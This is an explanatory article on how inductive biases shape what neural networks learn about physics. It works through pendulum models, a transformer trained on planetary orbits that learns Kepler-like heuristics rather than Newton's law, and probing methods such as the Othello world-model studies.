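*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* proposes to make the dependence explicit by measuring the length of a program for a learner that already has access to some store of information, such as the contents of the internet. Another learner can then beat the ideal one only to the extent that its own code contains further information about the data. On this view, what people know about a domain is one more input, and Sutton and Cranmer disagree about how much it helps.

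The training objective also biases what a model learns. Training a transformer to predict a planet's next position favours a compact description of those positions, and Kepler's ellipse is enough for that. An ordinary transformer also performs a fixed amount of computation for each prediction. Newton's law takes one line to write, but using it to compute where a planet will be in a year may take thousands of small steps. Goldblum and colleagues note that the limit on computation excludes many short algorithms that would generalise well, and that transformers learn shortcuts instead. Solomonoff's learner ignores running time, so it can settle on a law that a transformer can't apply within its fixed computation.

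In principle, a weak, general bias could be enough. Goldblum and colleagues point out that a few lines of code can express an important symmetry, so an ideal learner without that symmetry built in would lose only the equivalent of those few lines. Real networks are not ideal learners, and only experiments in each domain can show how much more they lose.

### Five places to put structure

**Architecture.** Suppose we want a network to predict a pendulum's motion. Let q be its angle from the vertical and p its momentum, which for a bob of mass m on a light rod of length l is ml² times the angle's rate of change. An ordinary network would take q and p and output how fast each is changing. Its small errors build up. If they add a tenth of a per cent to the energy on every swing, the simulated pendulum has 2.7 times its original energy after a thousand swings.

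A Hamiltonian neural network, which Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski introduced in 2019, outputs a single number H(q, p) instead. The computer differentiates H and obtains the motion from Hamilton's equations:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

Training adjusts H until these rates match the observed ones. For a pendulum without friction, the right H is the total energy, p²/(2ml²) + mgl(1 − cos q), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The equations then give dq/dt = p/(ml²) and dp/dt = −mgl sin q, as they should. But H stays constant along the motion even if training has not found the right function:

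dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(dq/dt) + (∂H/∂p)(dp/dt) = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0

The guarantee applies to the learned H, which matches the true energy only as well as training allows, and finite time steps add a small error. Still, the energy no longer rises steadily.

Building in Hamilton's equations causes errors on a real pendulum, because friction slows it down. Friction adds a term −γp to dp/dt, where γ is its strength, and no function H(q, p) can produce that term. A patch of nearby starting points in the plane of q and p keeps its area as it moves under Hamilton's equations, whereas friction shrinks the patch towards a single point at rest. More data cannot fix the errors, because the right answer is not among the functions the network can express.

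Hamilton's equations also require the momentum, which a camera does not record. In a double pendulum, where one pendulum hangs from another, each momentum depends on the speeds of both arms and on masses that the designer may not know. Lagrangian neural networks, which Miles Cranmer and colleagues proposed in 2020, do not need the momentum because they learn a function L(q, v) of the angle q and its rate of change v. The acceleration follows from the Euler–Lagrange equation, d/dt(∂L/∂v) = ∂L/∂q. For the simple pendulum, L is kinetic minus potential energy, so ∂L/∂v = ml²v and ∂L/∂q = −mgl sin q, and the acceleration is −(g/l) sin q. These networks also conserve energy, so their basic form cannot model friction.

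**Loss.** Physics-informed neural networks, which Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis developed, put the equation in the loss. Suppose the network u(t) gives the pendulum's angle at time t, and measurements exist only for the first two seconds. The loss is

average of (u(t) − measured angle)² + λ × average of (u″(s) + (g/l) sin u(s))²

The first average runs over the times t of the measurements. The second runs over times s that the designer chooses, which may extend to ten seconds, and it is zero when u satisfies the pendulum equation at all of those times. The designer has to supply the form of the law but not the value of g/l, which training can fit to the data along with the network's parameters.

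The penalty doesn't guarantee that the network learns the right motion. A motionless pendulum satisfies the equation perfectly, so a flexible enough network could fit the measurements for two seconds, drop to zero between two of the chosen times, stay there, and incur almost no penalty. A wrong equation does less damage in the penalty than in the architecture, though. If the real pendulum has friction and the equation leaves it out, a small λ still allows the network to fit the measurements. Beyond them, only the wrong equation guides the network.

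A designer can introduce a bias through the training data. For example, rotating a whole planetary system rotates every acceleration by the same angle, and a designer can teach a model this rule by adding rotated copies of each observation. Suppose a planet at (1, 0), with its star at the origin, accelerates in the direction (−1, 0). After a quarter turn, the planet is at (0, 1) and accelerates in the direction (0, −1). Two more quarter turns bring the total to four training examples from one observation.

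Lavie and colleagues attribute the benefit to averaging. Suppose a network predicts a quantity that rotation leaves unchanged, such as an energy whose true value is −1, and its predictions for four rotated copies are −0.8, −1.1, −1.3 and −0.9. Their squared errors average 0.0375, but the mean prediction, −1.025, has a squared error of only 0.0006. For the usual losses, the error of the mean prediction is never larger than the average error of the individual predictions. Training on rotated copies pushes a network toward the symmetry but doesn't guarantee it, whereas an equivariant network satisfies it exactly.

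Augmentation gives the network false examples when the assumed symmetry does not hold. If a designer rotates a film of a falling ball by a quarter turn, the ball falls sideways. The laws of motion have no preferred direction, but gravity sets one in the laboratory. To make the rotated film correct, the designer would have to give the network the direction of gravity as an input and rotate that as well.

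**Input format.** The choice of units can determine which rule a learner finds. Suppose a linear model is trained to predict an object's weight in newtons from its mass and volume, using only samples of water. A litre of water has a mass of one kilogram, so a rule based on mass and a rule based on volume fit the data equally well. Among all the rules that fit, gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. With kilograms and litres, that rule is weight = 4.9 × mass + 4.9 × volume. For a litre of iron, which has a mass of 7.9 kilograms, it predicts about 44 newtons, but the true weight is about 77.

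If the designer records mass in grams instead, the mass numbers become a thousand times larger, a tiny coefficient on mass is enough to fit the data, and the model predicts 77 newtons. If the designer keeps kilograms and records volume in millilitres, the model predicts 9.8 newtons, as if the iron were water. The three models have the same data, architecture and loss. Lavie and colleagues describe a similar effect in fitting polynomials, where rescaling the terms changes how strongly the fit favours the simpler ones. For a transformer, how the designer splits coordinates into tokens and how many past positions the model receives are biases of the same kind.

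No choice of format guarantees the right law, and a bad choice is hard to notice because all three models predict the weight of water perfectly. Adding a few examples of other substances fixes this.

**Search language.** Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits the data, built from operations the designer chooses. If those include sine, it can recover the exact law from data on a one-metre pendulum, acceleration = −9.8 sin q. If they include only addition and multiplication, it may return something close to −9.8q + 1.63q³. The two formulas agree to within a tenth of a per cent at an angle of 30 degrees. When the pendulum is balanced upside down, however, the true acceleration is zero and the polynomial gives about 20 radians per second squared. The method guarantees a formula that people can read and check, but a formula built from the wrong operations can look just as much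 like a law as the right one.

The criterion for ranking formulas can also build in structure. In 2009 Schmidt and Lipson reported that their program had found conservation laws in recordings of swinging pendulums without prior knowledge of physics. Three years later, Hillar and Sommer showed that the program's ranking criterion already incorporated Newton's second law and Hamilton's equations.

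## A transformer trained on planetary orbits

Planetary motion is a convenient test of what a general-purpose network learns, because physicists know the law, a computer can simulate as many orbits as needed, and an ordinary transformer has no gravity built in. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Keyon Vafa of Harvard and Peter Chang, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT ran this test on a large scale. They trained a transformer to predict where planets will be next, as Kepler did, and then looked for signs that it had learned Newton's law.

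### Accurate positions, nonsensical forces

Each simulated system had a star of 0.5 to 5 solar masses and between one and ten planets. The orbits ranged from 0.3 to 42 astronomical units (AU), where one AU is the Earth's average distance from the Sun. Because no planet had more than a thousandth of the Sun's mass, the simulations left out the planets' pull on one another, so every planet moved on a perfect ellipse.

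The computer recorded positions every week in half of the systems and every six months in the other half, and a marker at the start of each sequence gave the interval. The researchers divided each coordinate's range, from −50 to 50 AU, into 7,000 bins, so each position became two tokens, one for x and one for y. This worked better than feeding in the coordinates as ordinary numbers. The training set held 10 million sequences of 1,000 positions, or 20 billion tokens, and the transformer had 109 million parameters.

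On new systems, the predictions reached an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation in the data that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect. But because the planets spread over tens of AU, an R² of 0.9999 would still allow a typical error of nearly 0.2 AU in each coordinate, which is further than the Earth travels in a week. More convincingly, on six-month steps, the transformer's mean squared error one step ahead was thousands of times smaller than that of a baseline that just repeats the planet's last position.

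The researchers then tested the transformer on Newton's law, which gives the force as Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ is the star's mass and r is the distance between them. Pretraining had involved no forces, so they fine-tuned the transformer on the orbits of our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the positions and having it predict the rest. A model that already represented the orbits in Newton's terms should need few examples, since it would only have to point each force vector at the Sun and shrink it with the square of the distance. The transformer predicted the vectors poorly. A comparison method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, which the paper calls an oracle, got them right with the same number of examples by averaging the forces at the two most similar labelled states.

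To see what rule the predictions followed, the team fine-tuned the transformer again, this time to predict only the strength of the force, using 10,000 simulated systems. They then ran symbolic regression on its predictions, separately for five random samples of solar systems.

| Sample | Formula that best fitted the predicted force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
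| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^(m₂))) |
| Oracle, all five samples | m₁m₂/r² |

Only two of the transformer's five formulas contain the distance, and none contains both masses. If m₁ is in units of the Sun's mass, the second formula gives practically the same force for every planet in the simulation. There is no good reason to think the network computes any of these expressions, since nested sines and cosines are typical of what a formula search returns when no short formula fits and it starts fitting the noise. The table shows that the predictions followed no short rule that carried over from one sample to the next, and the oracle's success rules out the search method as the cause.

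The test was harder than it looks because the pretraining data contained no information about the planet's mass, m₁, although the force is proportional to it. A light planet's mass has no effect on its path, since it cancels when force is divided by mass to give acceleration. To allow for this, Vafa and colleagues revealed two force values from every test orbit during fine-tuning, which is enough to fix the product m₁m₂ for that orbit. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass circling their common centre of mass. These paths reveal both masses, since the relative sizes of the two orbits give the ratio of the masses and the period gives their sum. Symbolic regression returned F ∝ m₁/e^r. This force at least falls with distance, but between 10 and 20 AU it falls by a factor of about 22,000, while Newton's falls by a factor of 4.

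The researchers concluded that the transformer relied on heuristics that differed across slices of the data. Their more formal test, the inductive bias probe, supported this conclusion. But Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the fine-tuning erased a force signal that the original network contained.

### Three language models on the same problem

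Vafa's team gave a similar task to OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. Symbolic regression on the models' predictions did not yield Newton's law either.

This failure differs from the transformer's. The training text of all three language models contained Newton's law many times, and each can state it on request, but they failed to apply it to a set of numbers. Stronger models have since replaced all three, so the result may be out of date, and it has little bearing on whether orbits alone lead a network to the law. Vafa said more broadly in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that "even for something like basic mechanics" there seems to be a long way to go.

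### What a bin can record

Liu and colleagues at Stanford argue that the orbit transformer failed because it lacked three inductive biases. The first is spatial smoothness, meaning that the network should represent nearby places similarly.

Cutting space into bins destroys this. The network represents each bin by a list of 768 numbers, its embedding, which starts out random. Bins 3,500 and 3,501 are neighbours in space, but at the start of training their embeddings are no more alike than those of any other two bins. The network has to learn the order of all 7,000 bins from data. Liu and colleagues used a linear probe on the trained network that Vafa's team had released to read each bin's coordinate from its embedding, and got an R² of about 0.86 for both x and y. When they plotted a circular orbit using the probe's coordinates, it broke up into four fuzzy clouds, one for each quarter of the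 circle.

They then measured how far scale could repair the map, using a simpler task in which a point swings back and forth along a line. The probe's shortfall from a perfect score followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Ten times the data cuts the shortfall by a factor of 14. Going from 128 bins to 7,000 requires about a hundred times the data to keep the map equally good. So on this formula data can stand in for built-in smoothness, at a steep but finite price. But when Liu and colleagues trained on up to 100 million tokens with 7,000 bins, the gains slowed markedly. A wider network did not help. Beyond about eight numbers per embedding the map stopped improving, and with 7,000 bins a width of 768 was no better than a width of 32.

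The poor map can't be the whole explanation, because the same network predicted positions very accurately. Its later layers must have recovered the planets' locations in a way that a linear probe of the embeddings misses. Liu and colleagues accept that the map might be stored nonlinearly.

The bins cause a second problem, which a short calculation brings out. Each bin is 100/7,000, or about 0.0143 AU, wide. That is a little over two million kilometres. The Sun's pull shifts a planet away from a straight continuation of its last step by (GM/r²)·Δt². In AU and years, GM for the Sun is 4π², so over one weekly step the shift for the Earth is

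39.5 × (7/365.25)² ≈ 0.0145 AU

which is almost exactly one bin. Jupiter is 5.2 times further out, so the pull is 27 times weaker and the shift is about 0.0005 AU, a small fraction of a bin.

Rounding hides an effect of this size. The shift is the sum of the first and third of three successive positions, minus twice the second. Rounding can move each position by up to half a bin, so the error in the shift is typically about 0.7 of a bin. That is most of the size of the effect for the Earth and nearly twenty times the effect for Jupiter.

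The data still contain the information, but it is spread over time. The bend in the path grows with the square of the interval between positions. Positions of Jupiter taken five weeks apart show a bend of about one bin, but a network that combines a hundred positions can determine the orbit well. The input format therefore favoured fitting a curve to the whole history over working out the force from the last few positions. Vafa's team chose bins before training because they gave better predictions.

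Using fewer bins would improve the map but make this second problem worse. With 128 bins across the same 100 AU, each would be 0.78 AU wide, and the Earth's whole orbit would fit into a few of them.

### Keeping a prediction stable

Feeding in coordinates as ordinary numbers removes both problems but creates another, which concerns the second bias, stability. Liu and colleagues simulated single planets orbiting a star fixed at the origin, with orbits of many shapes and 100 positions each. They gave the network the first 50 positions and had it generate the next 50, using each prediction as input for the one after. The errors started small but grew quickly, and the predicted planet often fell into the star or flew off to infinity. Bins offer some protection because they restrict every prediction to a fixed list of values.

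The remedy was to add random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the true next position as the target. This teaches the network to correct small errors instead of passing them on. A moderate noise level worked best, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on orbits 0.5 to 2 units in size. With noise added and each method at its best settings, continuous coordinates beat bins at every amount of training data. Without noise, they could do worse than bins when the training set was large, which probably explains why Vafa's team, who trained on 20 billion tokens, preferred bins.

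Accurate predictions can drift in other systems too. In *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, Bao (2026) trained a video-prediction model on a frictionless pendulum and found an internal quantity that closely tracked the pendulum's energy. This quantity stayed nearly constant while the model received real frames but drifted once the model ran on its own predictions. Correcting the drift at every step reduced the error over 50 steps by about 3%.

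### Kepler with a long memory, Newton with a short one

After adding biases towards smoothness and stability, Liu and colleagues had a transformer that predicted orbits well but still used Kepler's solution. Their third bias was temporal locality, the assumption that the next state depends only on the immediate past. They imposed it by shortening the context, the number of past positions that the network receives. They then used linear probes to look in the network's activations for the gravitational force and for the shape of the ellipse, given by the half-lengths of its long and short axes and a vector that points towards the closest approach.

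| Context | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse | Error over many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | higher |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | lower |

Between these extremes the change was gradual. Each increase in the context made the ellipse easier to read and the force harder.

An R² of 0.9 may mean very little here. In the pendulum study, Bao found that even untrained networks with random parameters contained functions whose correlation with the energy reached 0.908, an R² of about 0.82. In a system this simple, almost any network that preserves the positions also preserves something close to every quantity one can calculate from them. The important difference in the table is between 0.9 and 0.999. Liu and colleagues also reported the best score from any layer, and they had to know in advance which quantities to look for.

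The network with the short context almost had to represent the force, because the planet's next step differs from its last only by the effect of gravity. A network given a hundred positions can predict the next step without representing the force.

### Nothing in the training called for the law

Kepler's and Newton's solutions agree on every closed orbit around a single star, so the first team's data could not distinguish them, however many billions of tokens it contained. The team's variation with two similar masses did not help, since each body still traces an ellipse around the common centre. Liu and colleagues write that the key to learning the law was not more data or larger models. This is too strong for the spatial map, which did improve with more data. For the choice between Kepler and Newton, the claim rests mainly on the fact that both solutions fit the same orbits, because the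 experiments varied the context and did not test whether a much larger network with a long context would eventually start computing forces.

The loss also counted only correct positions, and for the half of the systems with six-month steps this probably worked against Newton's solution. Suppose the Earth was at x = 1 AU six months ago and is now at x = −1. The one-line Newtonian rule, which continues the last step and adds the Sun's pull, puts it at

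2 × (−1) − 1 + 39.5 × 0.25 ≈ 6.9 AU

six months from now. The Earth will really be back at 1 AU. The rule is accurate only for short steps, so the network would have to take something like 26 weekly steps in sequence within a single prediction, and it had twelve layers. Moving a planet along an ellipse takes the same amount of work for a week as for a century.

Models trained for other goals can also succeed without learning the law. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) tested systems that learn to control simple simulated machines, such as a pole balanced on a cart, using an internal model of how the machine moves. In a model trained on 30 control tasks, the paper found no correlation between the model's reward on a task and the accuracy of its internal predictions.

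### A general bias or a hint?

Liu and colleagues present their three biases as simple and general, and two clearly are. Almost any physical quantity varies smoothly, and almost any forecaster benefits from correcting its own errors. The third, the limit of two positions, is harder to classify.

Setting the context length to two built in nothing about stars, masses or inverse squares, all of which the network had to get from the data. Choosing one length out of a hundred also conveys less than seven bits of information, but this choice relied on knowing the physics. Liu and colleagues chose two because Newton's equation of motion is second order, so a planet's position and velocity at one moment determine where it goes next. A researcher studying a system with unknown laws would not know the right number, and would usually try several values and keep the one with the lowest error on held-back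 data. Here that method would have picked the long context, and with it Kepler's solution.

A context of two positions was also right only for their data. Every planet in it circled the same star, with GM set to 1, so the network could store the star's pull in its parameters. In the first experiment the star's mass varied tenfold from system to system, and two positions do not reveal it. A network would need at least three, and many more with bins 0.0143 AU wide. The short-context network learned the force around one particular star, a rule that covers orbits of many shapes but does not carry over to another star. If its star lost a tenth of its mass, the network would go on computing the old force, because two positions do not reveal the change. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network which has found the mechanism will generalise far outside its training data, but they did not test whether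 theirs does.

Evidence from other systems is mixed. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) studied simple rules that turn one number into the next. On the logistic map, a rule of this kind that can produce chaos, a transformer with a context of four states reproduced the correct repeating period in 73.7% of cases, against 24.5% with 255 states. This gives only limited support for short contexts, because 255 states was far longer than any training sequence and the model with that context failed even on familiar cases. The paper itself warns against reading the gap as a defect of long contexts. *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context* (2026) made a cleaner comparison by retraining its model at each context length. A longer context lowered the error on familiar kinds of data, so a developer who looked only at those would again choose it, but out of distribution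 the benefit soon ran out.

Locality is a reasonable general assumption for physics, but the choice of exactly two inputs is a hint. Limiting transformers in general to their last two inputs would not work, since a language model that received only the last two words could not follow a sentence.

### Would richer data have done the same work?

A supporter of scaling could fairly object that the first experiment used many examples of one kind. If the data had included interacting planets, comets that never return and stars that lose mass, the Keplerian solution would have made errors, and training to predict positions would have rewarded learning the law. Neither team trained on systems of three or more bodies that pull on one another, so their experiments do not answer the objection.

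Adding the missing forces might not have been enough in the first experiment. When Jupiter is closest to the Earth, its pull shifts the Earth by less than a millionth of an AU over a weekly step, or about 1/18,000 of a bin. A simulation that included this pull would have produced nearly the same tokens as one that left it out. The extra physics could have affected the loss only if the researchers had used heavy planets, close encounters or a finer record of positions.

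The training data also has to vary in the right way. *Semigroup-JEPA* (2026) analyses a model that learns from scenes with different strengths of gravity, and notes that low error on the training values doesn't guarantee low error on a new one. A guarantee requires an assumption about the form of gravity's effect on the motion, and training values that vary enough to determine that effect. For an object in free flight, the change in velocity is proportional to gravity, so two well-separated values are enough in principle. The guarantee weakens as the new value moves away from the training values relative to their spread. More data therefore makes the model reliable in new conditions only when combined with an assumption about how those conditions affect the motion, and that assumption is an inductive bias.

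Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested control systems, which come closer to the richer data that the objection asks for. A controller pushes the machine at every step, so a model can't just extend a fixed curve and has to work out how each push changes the motion. The researchers concluded that none of the models solved its task by faithfully modelling the dynamics. The input format mattered a lot here too. When TD-MPC2 learned from images, which show positions but not velocities, its internal predictions for the pendulum and the cart were almost worthless. When the researchers removed the parts that estimate reward and choose actions, and planned with the internal model alone, its performance on those two tasks dropped sharply. Versions that received positions and velocities directly had accurate internal predictions and performed as well after the removal as before.

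## How to tell whether a law is inside a model

Two teams looked for Newton's law in a transformer trained on orbits and came to opposite conclusions. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* fine-tuned the network to predict forces and got formulas that made no physical sense. Internò and colleagues repeated the experiment but also fitted a simple readout to the activations of the unchanged network. The readout gave a force that falls roughly with the square of the distance. Both results can be right, because the readout tests what the network encodes, while fine-tuning tests what it does with a new task.

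### Reading a frozen network

At each layer, a network turns its input into a list of numbers, its activations. To build a linear probe, an investigator runs many inputs through the network, records the activations h, and works out the true value of some quantity s for each input, such as the force on a planet. The probe is the formula

ŝ = Wh + b

Training the probe adjusts only W and b to bring ŝ as close as possible to s, and leaves the network's parameters unchanged. If the probe also works on new inputs, a weighted sum of the activations can recover the quantity. The method therefore tests whether the network encodes a law's variables.

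Investigators keep the probe simple because one with enough layers could calculate the force from the planet's positions even if the network had not. In studies of language, even a linear probe can score well by memorising which word goes with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, a control task that gives each word a random label. If the probe does almost as well on random labels, its success on the real ones is little evidence that the network encodes them.

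A more serious weakness of probing is that a network may encode a quantity without using it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image transformer to count up to ten black shapes on a grid, which it did perfectly. The network splits the image into patches and forms its answer in a separate summary token. In the last layers, a linear probe on a patch containing a shape recovered the total count more than 90% of the time. But when Huang and Chang copied the activations of such a patch from a run on an image with two shapes into a run on an image with one, the network still answered "one". In the middle layers, the probe recovered the count poorly, yet copying the same patch's activations changed the answer to "two".

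Probes can overstate or understate what a network uses. A much better test is to copy or edit its activations and check whether the output changes.

### The board inside an Othello network

The best-known success of probing involves the game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move must trap at least one enemy disc between two of the player's own, which flips it. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network was given each game only as a list of squares, without the board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. When the researchers trained it without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, its error on the full range of games was still only 0.02%, so it had not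 just memorised games.

Li and colleagues then probed for the colour of the disc on each square. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the error rate of about 27% on a network with random parameters. Two-layer probes got as few as 1.7% wrong.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that earlier linear probes had been trained to predict the wrong variable. The network encodes whether an Othello disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, which changes with every move, rather than whether the disc is black or white. A linear probe trained on the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" was right on 99.6% of squares, compared with 75% for one trained on colours. A failed probe is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the information, as *Representation in large language models*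 (2025) argues.

The Othello network also uses its internal board to predict moves. Nanda and colleagues changed the activations so that the probe would read one square differently, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.7 without the edit to 0.1 with it. But the network also seems to use shortcuts, since from about the middle of the game it often had the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the complete board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy, so its presence does not depend on one architecture.

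### Why legal moves are not enough

A program can make legal moves almost all the time without knowing anything about the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If the columns are 1,000 rows high, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

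Vafa and colleagues tested models by comparing whole continuations. Two histories that lead to the same state should allow exactly the same continuations, and two that lead to different states should differ in at least one. They applied this test to transformers trained on directions between 4,580 Manhattan intersections, based on taxi trip records. One model, trained on the shortest routes, almost always predicted a legal turn, and a linear probe recovered the current intersection 91% of the time. But the model scored only 0.10 out of 1 for treating two routes to the same place alike.

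This mattered when the researchers forced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with random legal ones. Without detours, 99% of its routes were valid. The share fell to 69% when they replaced 1% of turns and to 8% when they replaced 10%. The detours tested prediction outside the training distribution, which neither the legal-turn score nor the probe had measured.

A model trained on random walks through the city did much better. It scored 0.50 for treating equivalent routes alike and almost 1 for telling different states apart, and at least 99% of its routes stayed valid when 10% of turns were replaced. Still, the street map reconstructed from its routes contained streets running in impossible directions.

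The Othello networks of Li and colleagues followed a similar pattern. The one trained on random games passed the new tests, while the one trained on championship games failed them. This supports the view that more varied data can bring a model closer to the true rules. But the random-walk and random-game datasets were also many times larger, so these comparisons don't separate the effect of variety from the effect of size.

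### Watching how a network learns

The inductive bias probe tests whether a network uses a law's variables on new tasks. The investigator chooses a set of states, such as the possible boards in Othello, and randomly labels each state 0 or 1. They then fine-tune the network on a few labelled inputs and have it predict labels for others. Because the labels are random, the network often cannot infer the label of a state it has not seen labelled. But if it generalises by state, it should give the same prediction for two inputs in the same state. The investigator repeats this with many random sets of labels and calculates two scores.

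The inductive bias towards respecting state, or R-IB, is the probability that two inputs in the same state get the same prediction. The inductive bias towards distinguishing state, or D-IB, is the probability that two inputs in different states get different predictions.

For example, suppose a walker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions and moves right (R) or left (L). The inputs R and RRL lead to position 2, while RR and RRRL lead to position 3. The table gives the predictions of three imaginary models for these four inputs, in that order, after fine-tuning on each possible set of labels.

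| Labels of positions 2 and 3 | Model that tracks position | Model that uses the last move | Model that uses the legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| R-IB | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| D-IB | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The model that uses the last move gives R and RRL the same prediction in only two of the four rows. The same is true of RR and RRRL, so its R-IB is 0.5. Four pairs of inputs lead to different positions. R and RR always get the same prediction, as do RRL and RRRL, and the other two pairs do so half the time. The average is 75%, so the D-IB is 0.25. The model that uses the legal moves gives positions 2 and 3 the same prediction, because the walker can go either way from both. It has a perfect R-IB but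 a D-IB of zero, so the test needs both scores.

Even the ideal model gets a D-IB of only 0.5, because two positions share a label half the time by chance. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* therefore rescales the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. On that scale, the three models would score 1 and 1, 0 and 0.5, and 1 and 0.

The paper ran the test on this walking task, which it calls a lattice, and on Othello. It compared networks pretrained to predict the next move with networks trained from scratch on the small labelled tasks. The LSTM in the table is an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary.

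| Network | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, from scratch | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, from scratch | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

All the pretrained networks predicted legal moves every time on the lattice and more than 99% of the time in Othello. But training on 20 million Othello games did not change the transformer's R-IB and lowered its D-IB. The LSTM did better than the transformer on the lattice, possibly because it has to carry the position forward in its summary. A transformer can reread all the moves at every step, and only needs to determine whether the walker is at an end.

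The researchers suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal next moves. For pairs of different boards, the pretrained transformer's D-IB was 0.46 when both allowed the same moves and 0.63 when they did not, and the other four architectures had a gap in the same direction. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the board itself, the predicted board often had discs of the wrong colour but still allowed exactly the right moves, which were all that training on next moves had rewarded.

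The pretrained transformer's Othello scores depended on the number of labelled examples. With ten examples, its R-IB was 0.86 and its D-IB 0.36, but with 500 they were 0.58 and 0.85. A single score is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison. Pretraining also raised the transformer's accuracy from 75% to 96% when the task was to say whether black or white had more discs. The network had learned a good deal about the board, as the probes had shown, but with only a few examples it did not generalise as if the board were all that mattered.

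The states of an orbit are continuous, so the researchers gave each state a number instead of a label. They fine-tuned the transformer on 100 datasets of 100 examples each, in which the numbers were simple functions of the planet's position and velocity and of the masses. The transformer often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

### Did the test destroy the law?

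Internò and colleagues argue that fine-tuning overwrites the knowledge it is supposed to measure. They fitted a linear readout to predict the force from a late layer of the frozen orbit network and tested it on 50 sets of orbits outside the training range. They did the same with several alternatives.

| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear readout of the frozen network | 0.91 |
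| Linear readout of the raw positions | 0.45 |
| Retraining the last layer only | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

They attribute the collapse to fine-tuning, which attaches a new output layer with random parameters and sends noisy early corrections back through the whole network. The training data were also narrow. In the solar-system experiment, every planet orbits a star of the same mass, so the network can reduce its loss with shortcuts that work only in that setting. In the later layers, the parameters changed by about 10%, and the activations bore little resemblance to the original ones. Speed and distance became harder to read from the neurons that had changed most, but mass did not.

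This is a good reason to distrust the solar-system result. It casts less doubt on the nonsensical formulas in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, because those came from fine-tuning on thousands of systems with stars of different masses. Distance was also only partly lost, with the best correlation dropping by about 0.15.

The frozen readout did not yield Newton's law either. Its best formula was 0.1/r² plus a leftover sine term, and the inverse-square part contained neither mass. Another formula from the same search, 1/(1/r + 1.16), makes the force grow with distance. The readout's correlation of 0.91 means it accounts for at most 83% of the variation in the force. Liu and colleagues could account for about 90% of that variation, on familiar orbits, in a network they classed as Keplerian.

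Internò and colleagues prove that if a network predicts the next state accurately, a linear readout can approximately recover the change in any physical quantity that does not curve too sharply. But a network that fits ellipses also predicts accurately, so the proof would apply to it too. A successful readout therefore doesn't show whether a network has learned Kepler's solution or Newton's.

Networks that had learned to predict the next state of a simulated gas showed a similar pattern. In a turbulent layer, the readout of the frozen network had a correlation of 0.83 with the gas's internal energy, and a formula search gave E ≈ 1.48P, where P is the pressure, close to the exact law E = 1.5P. Since pressure was one of the network's inputs, the same kind of readout applied to the inputs could have found this law without the network. The comparison with raw inputs reached a correlation of only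 0.32, but it fitted a separate coefficient for every variable at every point, which is much harder. Fine-tuning lowered the network's correlation only slightly here, to 0.81.

In a simulated red supergiant star, the formula was E ≈ 1.45P + 0.42ρv², where E is the internal energy, P the pressure, ρ the density and v the speed of gas towards or away from the centre. The ρv² term has the right units, but internal energy excludes the energy of bulk motion, so the term is at best a proxy for something else.

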